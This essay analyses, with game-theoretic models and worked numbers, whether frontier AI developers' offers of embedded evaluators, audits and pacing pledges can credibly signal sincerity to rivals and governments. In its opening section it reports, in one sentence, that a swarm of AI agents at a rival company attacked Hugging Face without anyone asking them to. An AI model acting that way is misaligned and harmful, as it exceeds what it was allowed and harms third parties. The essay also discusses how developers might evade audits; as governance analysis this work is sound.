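# Whether AI developers' audit and safety offers to rivals and states can signal sincerity

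## What do AI developers offer, and what would it mean for an offer to be sincere?

Frontier developers are the companies that build AI models at or near the highest level of capability. They know a good deal more about those models than anyone outside does, so rivals, governments and the public have to decide how far to trust what the companies tell them. On 12 September 2026 the chief executive of one such company, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, published an essay that asked the whole industry to slow down. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and a swarm of AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) at the rival company OpenAI had attacked Hugging Face, an online repository for AI software, though nobody had asked them to. He proposed three steps:

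1. Embedded evaluators. Every frontier developer gives a team of outside assessors ongoing access like an employee's. The assessors check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help judge alignment, meaning how well a model's behaviour matches what its makers intend, both in finished models and during training.
2. Democratic coordination. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei noted that some of this is legally difficult and needs government support.
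3. Global coordination. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. His suggested starting point, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, was a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons.

Anthropic committed unilaterally and immediately to the embedded evaluators, while the other two steps need other people's agreement. Nolan reports that the evaluators would get the same access as the company's own risk-assessment teams and could publish without its editorial control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, soon said that his company would host evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

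An official or a strategist at a competing company who reads the essay would want to know whether an insincere company would have written the same thing. Readers disagreed at once. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, describes a spectrum of reactions, from "marketing ploy" ahead of Anthropic's stock-market listing to the complaint that slowing down is nowhere near enough. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow. A leader can gain from a slowdown whether or not it believes the safety case, so pointing to the gain doesn't settle much about its sincerity.

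### What each kind of offer costs the developer

Publishing test results is the easiest offer for a developer to make, because the developer picks the tests, runs them and writes the report. The newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, values the risk reports that Anthropic and OpenAI publish, partly because they often embarrass the companies. He also doubts that anyone could specify a report that a determined company couldn't game. Both points seem right. An embarrassing admission is better evidence of sincerity than a table of good scores, because a company that only wanted to look good would have cut it.

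Giving a government institute access to a model goes further, because people the developer doesn't employ can test a working model. The developer loses control of the questions they ask and risks officials learning something they will act on. But it may still decide which version of the model to hand over and when, and the testers need not be given access to training records, incident logs or staff.

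How much a developer gives up in an outside audit depends mostly on what the auditors see and who decides what they publish. *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* (UA.News) describes three levels of access at Anthropic. Reviewers at the lowest level do narrow checks and need the company's permission to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without permission. The top level gives access close to an employee's, and so far only METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, has it. These differences matter because researchers had worried that leading developers could sway reviews by limiting publication and controlling sensitive information, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. But an honest company also has information to protect. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators*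 (2026) that some of its safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive.

A developer that lets a competitor test its model exposes the model to people who know exactly where to look and who profit from finding flaws. So a clean result from a competitor should be more persuasive than one from a friendly reviewer, unless the two companies have agreed to go easy on each other.

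Restraint slows a developer's work, and developers often offer it only on the condition that others slow down too. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how frontier developers might handle dangerous models, describes one such scheme. A company whose model fails a set of tests for dangerous capabilities pauses certain work. Other developers hear of the discovery and pause related work, and everyone resumes only after reaching safety thresholds. In the loosest version, the scheme is voluntary and relies on public pressure. The condition protects a careful developer from losing ground to rivals who carry on, but it also lets a careless one promise a great deal while giving up nothing. The blog Tech Trenches, in *Same Song, New Ticker*, dismissed an earlier Anthropic pledge of this kind as one "that never has to be kept", since at least one rival would always refuse.

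### What sincerity covers

A developer is sincere about an offer if it would carry the offer out on the stated terms once somebody accepted it, and would then keep to it. Sincerity therefore concerns what the developer would do, including in situations that may never arise. It is separate from whether the developer is safe, competent, or motivated by concern for humanity. It also applies to each offer separately, so a company could mean what it said about evaluators but not what it said about slowing down.

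When an offer's stated terms are vague, hardly any conduct breaks them, so the offer is easy to make sincerely. Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, endorsed Amodei's call to pace the frontier. According to Outlook India, he then added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could hold new capabilities back from public release. Amodei had asked for limits on the rate of progress, so both men could sincerely agree to "pacing" and mean different things by it. The evaluator pledge is also vague, though less so. Six days after the essay, Anthropic acknowledged in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that no standards yet existed for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

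A developer that admits inspectors everywhere and hides nothing is sincere even if its model will do terrible damage. Readers could easily mistake that openness for proof that the model is safe. The example isn't far-fetched: Nolan reported that in the same week Anthropic promised to let evaluators in, its safety lead Evan Hubinger wrote that he put the chance of AI killing all humans within a decade above 10%. A sincere developer may also be incompetent, keeping every promise without knowing what is wrong with its own model. Good faith won't reveal those problems, which is one good reason to want inspectors. Anthropic lists finding the company's blind spots among the things embedded evaluators can do.

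The opposite case is a developer with no interest in safety that lets evaluators in to please large customers and raise its share price, then keeps every term, including the ones that hurt it. The definition counts this developer as sincere too. Some readers will object, but a rival or regulator needs to predict what the developer will do, and a company that reliably does the right thing for money is a better partner than one that means well and gives up. Motive still matters as evidence of how long the conduct will last. If customers stop caring, the commercial developer loses its reason to continue, and a receiver who knew the motive could have predicted that.

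Amodei's own theory of influence relies on such motives. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, a sequel to the essay, Amodei (2026) describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that they chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. This works as long as those companies care about hiring, whether or not they care about safety.

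### Talk, cost and telling developers apart

In game theory's terms, the developer is the sender, and the rival, government or public that must decide what an offer shows is the receiver. The sender has private information because it knows whether it would really keep the terms and the receiver can't observe this. A signal is anything the receiver can see and use to improve its guess. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, counts silences and visible actions as signals, along with statements, and lists agreeing to an independent audit among her examples. She also argues that a declared commitment to behave ethically can't by itself signal ethical intent. The declaration would have to correlate reliably with ethical behaviour, and that depends on how hard it is to fake.

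Cheap talk is the easiest kind of offer to fake because it requires no sacrifice, binds no one, and can't be checked. It can still be true and useful. Two people who want to meet and don't mind where can agree on a place just by talking, since neither gains by lying. The more the speaker's and listener's interests diverge, the less reason the listener has to believe the speaker. Much of the September essay is close to cheap talk. Calling on other companies and governments to coordinate commits Anthropic to very little, and an insincere company could have made the same call.

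A costly signal is an act or pledge whose burden makes it less attractive to an insincere sender than to a sincere one. Anthropic and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for outside evaluation, but a dollar costs an insincere company as much as it costs a sincere one. The risk to trade secrets also falls on both. The insincere company bears most of the risk that an evaluator with real access and freedom to publish will catch it doing something other than what it claims. So the embedded evaluators are the part of Amodei's plan that an insincere company would find least comfortable. But announcing evaluators is much easier than letting them in, and Zvi thinks the promise of employee-like access has already not been fully kept.

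In what theorists call a separating outcome, sincere and insincere developers act differently, so the receiver can learn something about a developer's sincerity from what it does. The receiver learns nothing about sincerity in a pooling outcome, because both kinds of developer act alike. Which outcome occurs depends on what each kind stands to gain and lose from its actions.

Good practices become less useful as signals of sincerity as they spread. OpenAI followed Anthropic on evaluators within days, and later that month Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI all signed a White House accord on independent evaluation. This may be excellent news for the public, but the signatures are almost no help in working out which of the six would keep its word under pressure, because all six signed. Amodei's hiring mechanism would also make good practices less useful as signals if it works as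 he describes.

An official can doubt that an audit offer shows much without accusing anyone of lying. Rosenstock cautions receivers against assuming that a signal means whatever its sender intended, because questioning the signal would then mean accusing the sender of bad faith. Signals can also mislead for more ordinary reasons, and a sender may have had no particular intention at all.

### Signal, commitment and evidence

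People often confuse signals, commitments and evidence. A signal is what making an offer shows about the developer, a commitment is what the offer binds the developer to do, and evidence is what an inspection finds. A single announcement can be strong on one and weak on the others.

Anthropic's training delay is a good example. Amodei disclosed on 30 November 2026 that the company had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, without requiring any rival to do the same (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. The company wanted time to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, from theft.

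Anthropic's six-week delay in starting training has some force as a signal. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading US companies are seldom more than a few months apart, and if he is right about the gap, the delay was a sacrifice. It is weak as a commitment, because Anthropic decides when the work is good enough for training to start. The evidence for it is weaker still, since Tech Trenches observes that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or will see the new one. The same blog partly answers this complaint by reporting that Anthropic's stock-market prospectus had already disclosed a delay of more than a month. A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so the disclosure is more credible than a claim that carries no penalty if false, even though no evaluator checked the dates.

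Amodei announced a second measure alongside the delay. After training each model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research meant to make future models more capable. This commitment is more binding than the first because it sets a specific period, so someone inside the company could detect a breach. The Indian Express, in *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, quotes Amodei's claim that embedded evaluators can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts". He describes them as the key to verifying any pacing commitment.

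Inspections can also provide evidence without signaling sincerity. Amodei wants governments to require other frontier developers to match Anthropic's step. Under such a law, inspectors would learn at least as much as under a voluntary offer, but a company's consent would no longer set it apart, because insincere developers would have to admit inspectors too. A regulator might be happy to lose that signal if it still got the evidence.

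### Why anyone needs to know

In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment* (2024), published two years before Amodei's essay, the AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that companies have a reason to skip precautions when they can't tell whether their competitors are taking them. Precautions slow a developer down, so a careful company loses if its competitors skip them. The same goes for armed forces. Credible signals would remove the reason to skip precautions, because it is easier to play safe when you know that others are doing so.

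OpenAI has written something like this reasoning into policy. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, the company changed its safety framework in 2025 so that it could relax its own requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable requirements. Under such a rule, OpenAI's beliefs about its rivals help determine how careful it has to be.

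What Brundage wants developers to demonstrate is broader than sincerity. An organisation is benign, in his sense, when outsiders can be highly confident of four things:

- It won't cause a catastrophe by accident, enable someone else to cause one, or guard its technology so poorly that a thief could.
- Its statements about risks, and about what it does to reduce them, are complete and accurate.
- So are its statements about how people use its technology.
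- It has no current plan to harm others, and if that changed, outsiders would see signs early enough to act.

A sincere audit offer could help establish each of these, but it doesn't guarantee any of them. The developer that lets auditors in but has a dangerous model fails on the first.

Brundage's argument rests on reasoning and historical analogy, and he doesn't measure how much corner-cutting comes from distrust. This matters because reassurance helps a company that cuts corners out of fear, but a company that would rather race whatever its rivals do will treat their slowing down as a chance to get ahead. 80,000 Hours describes an incentive of this kind, in which each week a company holds back gives rivals another week to win its customers, investors and researchers. Both motives probably operate in the same firms, so the strength of Brundage's case depends on how much of the corner-cutting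 comes from fear.

He acknowledges that the signalling is difficult. AI has so many uses that no one can readily show a system to be harmless, and disclosing the information that would help may compromise security, privacy or intellectual property. He finds encouragement in arms control, where rival states negotiated inspections of each other's nuclear weapon facilities, and in chemical plants, where inspectors look for weapons production while protecting trade secrets. For AI he suggests neutral auditors who vouch for a claim without passing on everything behind it, disclosure in small reciprocal steps, and rewards for whistleblowers who expose false claims. In 2024 he judged that no pre-release testing in the industry had come close to meeting his standard. He also conceded that a decisive signal might require a developer to give up freedom of action it isn't willing to lose.

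## When does a costly offer separate sincere developers from insincere ones?

The standard answer comes from Spence's (1973) *Job Market Signaling*, which considers job applicants who know more about their own ability than employers do. Spence assumed that education teaches nothing useful, and argued that it can still tell employers something about ability, but only if it costs able applicants less than it costs others, counting time and effort as well as money. If it costs everyone the same, everyone who faces the same wages makes the same choice, so employers learn nothing from a diploma.

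In Spence's example, less able applicants are worth 1 to an employer and more able ones are worth 2. Each unit of education costs the less able 1 and the more able a half. The employer pays a wage of 2 to anyone who meets an education requirement and 1 to everyone else. If the requirement is 1.5 units, a less able applicant who studied would end up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, and a more able one would end up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25. Since either could get 1 without studying, only the more able study. Any requirement between 1 and 2 units separates the groups this way. Below 1 everyone studies, and above 2 nobody does. Raising the requirement from 1.1 to 1.9 units increases the more able applicants' cost from 0.55 to 0.95 but gives the employer no more information.

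An audit offer separates sincere developers from insincere ones when a sincere developer would lose less by making the offer than it would gain from being believed, and an insincere developer would lose more than it would gain.

### A worked example

Suppose being believed is worth 10 to any developer, because it brings lighter regulation, easier sales or rivals who slow down too. Any developer that hosts auditors loses 4 through staff time, delay and the risk that secrets leak. A sincere developer therefore comes out 6 ahead, so it makes the offer.

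An insincere developer also bears the cost of 4. Suppose it won't keep the terms, perhaps because they would end a practice its business depends on, so the auditors may catch it. If the chance of being caught is 0.5 and the loss is 20, including any trust it forfeits, the expected loss is 0.5 × 20 = 10 and its total cost is 14. That is more than the 10 it would gain, so it makes no offer, and a receiver who sees an offer can conclude that the developer is sincere.

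The offer stops separating sincere developers from insincere ones if the auditors are too unlikely to catch an insincere one. An insincere developer's expected cost is 4 + 20*p*, where *p* is the chance of detection, and this equals the 10 it gains from the offer when *p* is 0.3. Below 0.3, both kinds of developer make the offer, so the receiver learns nothing from it, even though each developer spends 4 to make it.

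The insincere developer may also want trust more than the sincere one does, because trust helps it hide what it is doing. If being believed is worth 16 to it, the threshold for the chance of detection solves 4 + 20*p* = 16, which gives 0.6. An audit with a 0.5 chance of catching a cheat, which was enough before, no longer separates the two developers.

| Developer | Chance of detection | Total cost | Value of being believed | Makes the offer? |
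|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere | none | 4 | 10 | Yes |
| Insincere | 0.5 | 14 | 10 | No |
| Insincere | 0.2 | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| Insincere, wants trust more | 0.5 | 14 | 16 | Yes |
| Insincere, wants trust more | 0.7 | 18 | 16 | No |

A receiver who can't improve the audit could try to raise the penalty instead. When being believed is worth 10, the expected loss from exposure has to exceed 6, so an audit that catches one cheat in ten needs a penalty above 60. The penalty has a limit, though, because a company can't lose more than it has.

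The example also assumes that auditors never accuse an honest developer. If they sometimes do, and a false accusation carries the same loss of 20, a sincere developer also stays silent once its chance of being falsely accused exceeds 30%. With these numbers, the audit separates the two types only if it catches insincere developers more than 30% of the time and falsely accuses sincere ones less than 30% of the time. Telling auditors to be more aggressive would probably raise both rates, and it could deter the developers whose offers would have been worth most.

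Receivers don't know how much a developer values trust, either. Suppose half of all developers are sincere, and the insincere ones divide evenly between those who value being believed at 10 and those who value it at 16. With detection at 0.5, every sincere developer and half of the insincere ones make the offer. A receiver who started at 50% confidence should then move to about 67% on seeing an offer. Most real offers probably separate the two groups only partially, as in this example, so it's more useful to ask how far an offer should move a receiver's estimate than whether it is a costly signal.

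In the simplified example, a developer that makes no offer must be insincere, but this inference is less reliable in practice. Feltovich et al. (2002) describe countersignalling, in which a sender whose quality is already fairly clear from other information declines to signal, and this show of confidence impresses the receiver more than a signal would have. A developer with an excellent record of openness might skip an audit offer for this reason, though few outsiders would say that any frontier developer has such a record.

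Mistaken beliefs about audit offers can also last longer than mistaken beliefs about diplomas. Spence's employer hires many people and sees how each one performs, so it eventually finds evidence against a mistaken belief about diplomas. He calls the beliefs that survive this process self-confirming. Governments and rivals deal with only a handful of developers and may never learn whether one of them would have kept its terms under pressure, so they could believe for years that only sincere firms invite auditors, even if this is false. On the other hand, Spence's applicants enter the market too rarely to build a reputation for honest signalling, while developers make offers year after year, so a record of kept terms can partly substitute for the signalling costs in his model.

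### Four kinds of cost

Political scientists took up the idea to explain how states make threats credible. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon, 1997) distinguished two methods. Leaders can tie their hands by ensuring that their own public will punish them if they don't follow through, or they can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops. *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) pointed out that these methods differ both in when the sender incurs the cost and in whether its later conduct changes that cost. Combining these two distinctions gives four kinds of cost, and Quek named the two that Fearon had not described installment costs and reducible costs.

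Imbrie, Daniels and Toner applied all four to AI in *Decoding Intentions* (2023), a brief from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Their summary defines costly signals as statements or actions for which the sender loses something if it backs down. This definition is too narrow for their own list, because the sender bears sunk costs and installment costs whether it backs down or not.

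A developer ties its hands by making a pledge that carries a penalty only if broken. CSET gives public commitments to test and evaluate models as an example. In an audit offer, a developer might announce that its evaluators can publish whatever they find, so that blocking a report would cause a scandal. The loss of 20 in the worked example includes penalties of this kind, which is why it fell only on the insincere developer. But the size of the penalty depends on the audience, which the developer can influence. Quek, Shoko Kohama and Atsushi Tago ran experiments in Japan based on a real dispute with China. According to the summary on Quek's University of Hong Kong page, leaders who backed down could use strategies that reduced the damage at home, but these generally did nothing for their reputation abroad. A developer that breaks an audit pledge will also have an explanation ready, and customers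 who like its product may accept one that a rival wouldn't.

Sunk costs are paid up front, and nothing the developer does later changes them. CSET mentions large investments in testbeds and other evaluation facilities. A developer that builds a secure room for auditors has spent the money whether or not it ever shows them anything important. Pure sunk-cost signals seem to be rare even among states. According to the University of Hong Kong page, Quek and Dan Altman reviewed the examples in the mainstream literature and found almost no clear-cut ones. They argue that states prefer to spend on things that would help them if war came. Developers have the same reason to prefer spending that is useful anyway. An evaluation facility helps reassure cautious customers, and that benefit lowers its net cost to an insincere developer too.

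Installment costs fall due in the future, whatever the sender does in the meantime. CSET gives sustained verification of AI systems as one example and tools that account for the use of AI chips in data centres as another. In an audit, the clearest installment cost is the time engineers must spend each week answering the evaluators' questions. But Quek points out that a sender can sometimes avoid later installments. Anthropic's planned investment in outside evaluation may be avoidable in this way, because a plan to spend money doesn't oblige the company to spend it. Quek suggests that such installments may need a tied-hands pledge to support them.

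Reducible costs are paid up front, but the sender can recover them through its later conduct. Quek's military example is building bomb shelters for civilians. The shelters cost money now but would reduce the harm a state suffers if it carried out its threat to fight. For AI, CSET lists investment in more interpretable models, whose inner workings people can understand. A developer that builds one pays extra at the start, but each later audit is easier, so it recovers some of the expense if it actually hosts audits.

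A cash deposit would be a purer case. The developer gives money to a third party and gets it back if it keeps the terms. The insincere developer that values being believed at 16 and has an even chance of getting caught faces a cost of 14, so it makes the offer. A refundable deposit of 5 adds an expected loss of 2.5, which raises its total cost to 16.5, so it drops out. The sincere developer gets the whole 5 back. A small deposit can therefore separate the two developers when a large building can't, provided that somebody notices when a developer breaks the terms.

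Most real offers combine several of these costs. In Quek's example of a nuclear base on an ally's territory, building the base is a sunk cost and running it is an installment cost. Embedding evaluators similarly involves a one-off expense to set up secure access, years of staff time, and a public promise that would be awkward to break. A receiver should give the most weight to the promise, because the expense and the staff time burden sincere and insincere developers about equally.

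### When deceivers gain most from trust

Even a large sacrifice may not prove that a developer is sincere if an insincere developer would lose just as much by making it. Patell and Guest (2026) show why in *Demonstrating Restraint*. They ask how the United States could assure its adversaries that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival, and they adapt Fearon's model of threats to assurances.

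In their model, the sender is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival can't tell which. The sender chooses a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack immediately. If the rival doesn't attack, the sender acquires an overwhelming advantage and chooses whether to exploit it. War reduces the sender's payoff by *c*. Exploiting the advantage is worth *V* to an aggressive sender and nothing to a restrained one.

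A restrained sender that is believed avoids a war, which is worth *c* to it. An aggressive sender that is believed avoids the same war and can also exploit its advantage, which is worth *c* + *V*. If both face the same sunk cost, the restrained sender will bear it only up to *c*, while the aggressive sender will bear it up to *c* + *V*. Any sunk cost high enough to deter the aggressive sender therefore also deters the restrained one. Installment costs fail to separate the two for the same reason.

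Setting *c* at 10 and *V* at 6 gives the two values in the worked example. With no risk of exposure, both kinds of developer would accept a burden of 4, but only the insincere developer would accept a burden of 12. A receiver who took acceptance of the larger burden as proof of good faith would therefore mistake the insincere developer for a sincere one.

Whether this applies to companies depends on whether deceivers gain more than sincere developers. An insincere developer gets everything that trust brings a sincere one, plus whatever it makes by breaking the terms. But it may keep that trust only until somebody finds out, whereas a sincere developer can benefit for decades. An offer that burdens both equally can therefore still separate them if trust is worth enough more to the sincere one. For example, if lasting trust is worth 16 to the sincere developer and brief trust is worth 10 to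 the insincere one, only the sincere developer would gain by accepting a burden of 12. Deceivers probably gain less in ordinary commercial matters, where cheating tends to come out while customers can still leave. Patell and Guest's scenario is much worse because the deceiver ends up too strong for anyone to punish, which they call the power shift problem.

Tied hands work better in their model. Suppose the sender would lose more than *V* by breaking the assurance. An aggressive sender then gives the assurance and keeps it, because exploiting its advantage would leave it worse off. This is a pooling outcome, so the rival learns nothing about what the sender wants, but it can still predict what the sender will do, which is what it needed to know.

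The worked example excluded this possibility by assuming that an insincere developer wouldn't keep the terms. If a developer could keep them with moderate sacrifice, a large enough expected penalty would make compliance the better choice, and the developer would become sincere in the sense that matters here. Separation requires an insincere developer that wouldn't comply even to avoid the penalty. In Patell and Guest's model, tied hands separate the types only if an aggressive sender would rather have war now than leave its advantage unused. The corporate equivalent is a company that would rather go without trust than live by the terms, perhaps because the auditors would find something it needs to hide.

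The rival doesn't need to be certain that the sender is sincere. It holds off from war as long as the chance of betrayal, multiplied by the loss from betrayal, is smaller than the loss from war. If it would lose 10 from war and 40 from betrayal, it can tolerate up to a one-in-four chance of betrayal. An offer that raised its confidence in the sender to 67% would leave a one-in-three chance, which is too high. If it would lose only 25 from betrayal, it could tolerate a chance of up to 40%, and the same offer would be enough. Patell and Guest think real adversaries are unsure whether an overwhelming advantage is possible, and that this makes modest reassurance more useful than the bleakest version of the model implies.

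### Reassurance when both sides are suspicious

Rival developers usually doubt each other, so each must both send signals and judge the other's. In Andrew Kydd's 2000 model of reassurance, each side may be trustworthy, preferring to cooperate if the other does, or untrustworthy, preferring to exploit the other's cooperation. Before the main decision, each can take a smaller cooperative step that leaves it open to exploitation. The step is reassuring if a trustworthy side would risk it and an untrustworthy side would not, even to lure the other into cooperating.

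A made-up example illustrates both limits. Each side gains 10 if both cooperate and 0 if neither does, and a side that is exploited loses 20. Exploiting a cooperative partner gains a trustworthy side 2 and an untrustworthy side 16, which is the only difference between the two types. Each side thinks the other is 50% likely to be trustworthy. They play one round for a fraction of these stakes, then a second for the full amount. A trustworthy side cooperates in the second round only if both sides cooperated in the first.

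With these payoffs, the first round separates trustworthy from untrustworthy sides when it is for between about 62% and 83% of the full stakes. At 70%, a trustworthy side expects 1.5 from cooperating and 0.7 from holding back, so it cooperates. An untrustworthy side expects 4.5 from playing along in order to exploit the full round and 5.6 from taking what it can immediately, so it reveals itself in the first round. A first round at 30% is too small, because the untrustworthy side would play along and wait, and one at 90% is too large, because even the trustworthy side would hold back.

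This works where an equal sunk cost failed, because the untrustworthy side has to pass up a real opportunity. The more it wants to exploit the other side, the more it gains from being trusted, but also the more it gives up by pretending. A developer could create this effect by leaving a competitor's commercial secrets alone when it could have used them, but not by spending money on a joint testing centre.

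A history of suspicion makes the first step harder to design. If each side in the example sees only a one-in-five chance that the other is trustworthy, no first step can separate trustworthy sides from untrustworthy ones, because any step small enough for a trustworthy side to risk is too small to deter an untrustworthy one. Developers in that position would have to change the payoffs, for instance by finding a third party who can punish a breach, before they could learn much from each other's small gestures.

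### What experiments have found

In all of these models, the receiver understands the sender's incentives. People may not reason this way, and several researchers have tested whether they do.

Quek ran four online experiments with 1,707 American adults in December 2017, one for each kind of cost. Every participant read that Country X had threatened to go to war if Country Z didn't withdraw from a disputed territory. Quek randomly assigned each participant one version of the threat, with a cost of 0, 2 or 10 on a scale where 10 meant "extremely costly". Participants then rated how likely X was to carry out the threat if Z stayed, from 0 (very unlikely) to 6 (very likely).

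| Kind of cost | Mean rating, cost 0 | Mean rating, cost 2 | Mean rating, cost 10 | Change from 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk | 3.42 | 2.99 | 4.27 | +0.85 |
| Tied hands | 4.45 | 4.18 | 4.91 | +0.46 |
| Installment | 4.00 | 3.85 | 4.35 | +0.35 |
| Reducible | 3.11 | 4.04 | 4.95 | +1.84 |

When costs were high, sunk, tied-hands and reducible costs each made the threat more believable than a free one. High installment costs also made it more believable, but that increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.147). Low costs helped only when they were reducible. For the other three kinds, the low-cost threat did slightly worse than the free one, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Quek connects this with Fearon's conjecture that a half-hearted signal may reveal that the sender can't bear the cost of a better one. If the pattern holds for audits, a developer that offers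 a token inspection may gain no more credibility than one that only talks.

The comparisons within each experiment are sound, but the column for free threats shows that the ranking of the four kinds of costly signal isn't secure. A free threat is the same in all four experiments, since a cost of zero can't be tied, recovered or paid in installments. Yet its average rating ranged from 3.11 to 4.45, depending on how the question described the zero cost. That 1.34-point gap is larger than the effect of a high cost in three of the four experiments. Reducible costs look so effective partly because they started from the lowest baseline. At the high cost level, their average rating was almost the same as that of tied hands.

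Those participants were bystanders who judged a story. Quek had earlier put people into the game itself, with money at stake, in *Are Costly Signals More Credible?* (2016). The University of Hong Kong page describes three controlled experiments. Senders randomly given high resolve were more likely to sink costs, as the theory predicts. Receivers didn't respond as the senders expected, and were equally likely to give way whether or not the sender had paid. Even free threats worked on 51% of receivers online and 56% in a laboratory sample from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The signal cost only 2 on the same ten-point scale, but Quek had set up the game so that in theory this was enough to separate high-resolve senders from low-resolve ones.

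Experienced politicians may be better at judging costly signals. In *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes* (2018), Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon ran a survey experiment on 89 current and former members of the Israeli Knesset and compared them with the public. Tied hands and sunk costs both affected how resolute the two groups thought a country was. How credible the politicians found the signals also depended on their general outlook on foreign policy. A sample of 89 is small for measuring such differences, but most studies include no decision-makers at all. *Do Costly Signals Matter?*, a George Washington University dissertation with four survey experiments on how people judge states' intentions, also found considerable support for costly signaling theory.

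Recipients can also trust an offer too much because it took effort to make, and for audit offers this may be the more worrying mistake. *Real-effort and Communication* (Bradley, 2024) tested promises instead of threats and varied how much effort it took to send one. Recipients trusted the laborious promises more often, although the people who sent them weren't significantly more trustworthy. When asked directly, recipients didn't believe that promises that took more effort were more reliable, so they seem to have rewarded effort without thinking that it proved anything. A developer with an elaborate audit programme could benefit from the same reaction.

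### From threats to reassurance

Most of this evidence comes from threats, where the receiver wants to know whether the sender will do something painful, such as going to war. An audit offer is closer to an assurance, where the receiver wants to know whether the sender will refrain from something profitable.

The results on sunk costs carry over least well from threats to assurances. The state that cares most about a disputed territory usually gains most from a successful threat, so it will accept a larger sunk cost than a bluffer would, and a cost that is equal for both can separate them. In the assurance game, the deceiver may be the one willing to accept the larger cost. The 0.85-point rise in Quek's experiment therefore reflects a sensible inference about threats, but someone who makes the same inference about an assurance could end up trusting the sender with the most to gain from lying.

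Tied hands carry over better, as long as somebody punishes a broken assurance. Quek (2017) studied this as type II audience costs, the political losses of a leader who enters a conflict after promising not to fight. The University of Hong Kong page divides these losses into a penalty for inconsistency and the forfeited credit for having been peaceful. Takei (2025), cited by Patell and Guest, concluded from a survey experiment that audience costs can make assurances credible. Patell and Guest are less hopeful about the extreme case, because American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to gain by it. A company's shareholders might likewise forgive a broken promise to a competitor, but customers and staff who chose the company because of that promise might not.

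There is more theory than evidence on reducible costs, and the large effect Quek found for them comes from threats alone. Bomb shelters reduce a state's losses from fighting, whereas an assurance needs something that reduces its losses from holding back. A refundable deposit does this, but Patell and Guest note that such arrangements have little precedent between states.

Breaches are also harder to detect. Everyone can see whether Country X went to war, and so whether it kept its word, but evaluators may not be able to tell a developer that withheld training records from one that had none. A penalty for breaking the terms doesn't deter a developer that expects to get away with it.

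## What does an offer show if the other side is expected to refuse it?

A developer that offers an audit usually gives up very little until somebody accepts. The audit itself takes staff time, leaks secrets and risks exposure, so a developer that expects a refusal can get favourable headlines while avoiding nearly all of these burdens. The same is largely true of a pledge to slow down only if every rival does, when the developer expects at least one rival to refuse.

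An offer is rejection-prone if its maker has reason to expect the other side to refuse it. Such an offer can still be sincere, since a developer might be willing to host a rival's inspectors while knowing that the rival will decline.

### What a refused offer is worth

In the earlier worked example, an accepted audit left a sincere developer 6 better off and an insincere one, with an even chance of getting caught, 4 worse off. Suppose the announcement also earns either developer 3 in public credit, whether or not anybody accepts. If *q* is the chance of acceptance, the sincere developer expects 3 + 6*q* and always makes the offer. The insincere developer expects 3 − 4*q*, which is positive when *q* is below 0.75. Below that point both make the offer, so the receiver can't use it to tell them apart.

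A developer can also announce an audit and back out once somebody accepts, for example by citing a legal difficulty or haggling over details until the auditors give up. If backing out lowers its payoff by 1, the insincere developer expects 3 − *q* from making the offer. That is still 2 when acceptance is certain, so it makes the offer however likely acceptance is.

| Chance of acceptance | Sincere developer | Insincere, must host the audit | Insincere, can back out for 1 |
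|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| 0.5 | 6.0 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| 0.75 | 7.5 | 0 | 2.25 |
| 0.9 | 8.4 | −0.6 | 2.1 |
| 1 | 9.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 |

A tougher audit doesn't solve this. If the chance of acceptance is one in ten, the audit would have to cause an insincere developer a loss of more than 30 to deter it from making the offer, and a developer that can back out at a loss of 1 will never face that audit. A large penalty for backing out helps only when acceptance is likely, because otherwise the developer can risk making the offer and host the auditors if it's accepted.

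The 3 points of credit may not depend on a gullible public. *The Politics of Blame* (Groseclose and McCarty, 2000) describes how a proposer can gain even when its audience draws reasonable conclusions. In the paper's model, Congress sends the president a bill, and voters who don't know his preferences watch what he does with it. Congress wants him to look extreme, so it sometimes writes a bill it knows he will veto, even though both would prefer some compromise to current law. Congress gains when voters think worse of the president, even if they think no better of Congress. In data from 1956 to 1992, the president's approval fell by about two percentage points after he vetoed a major bill.

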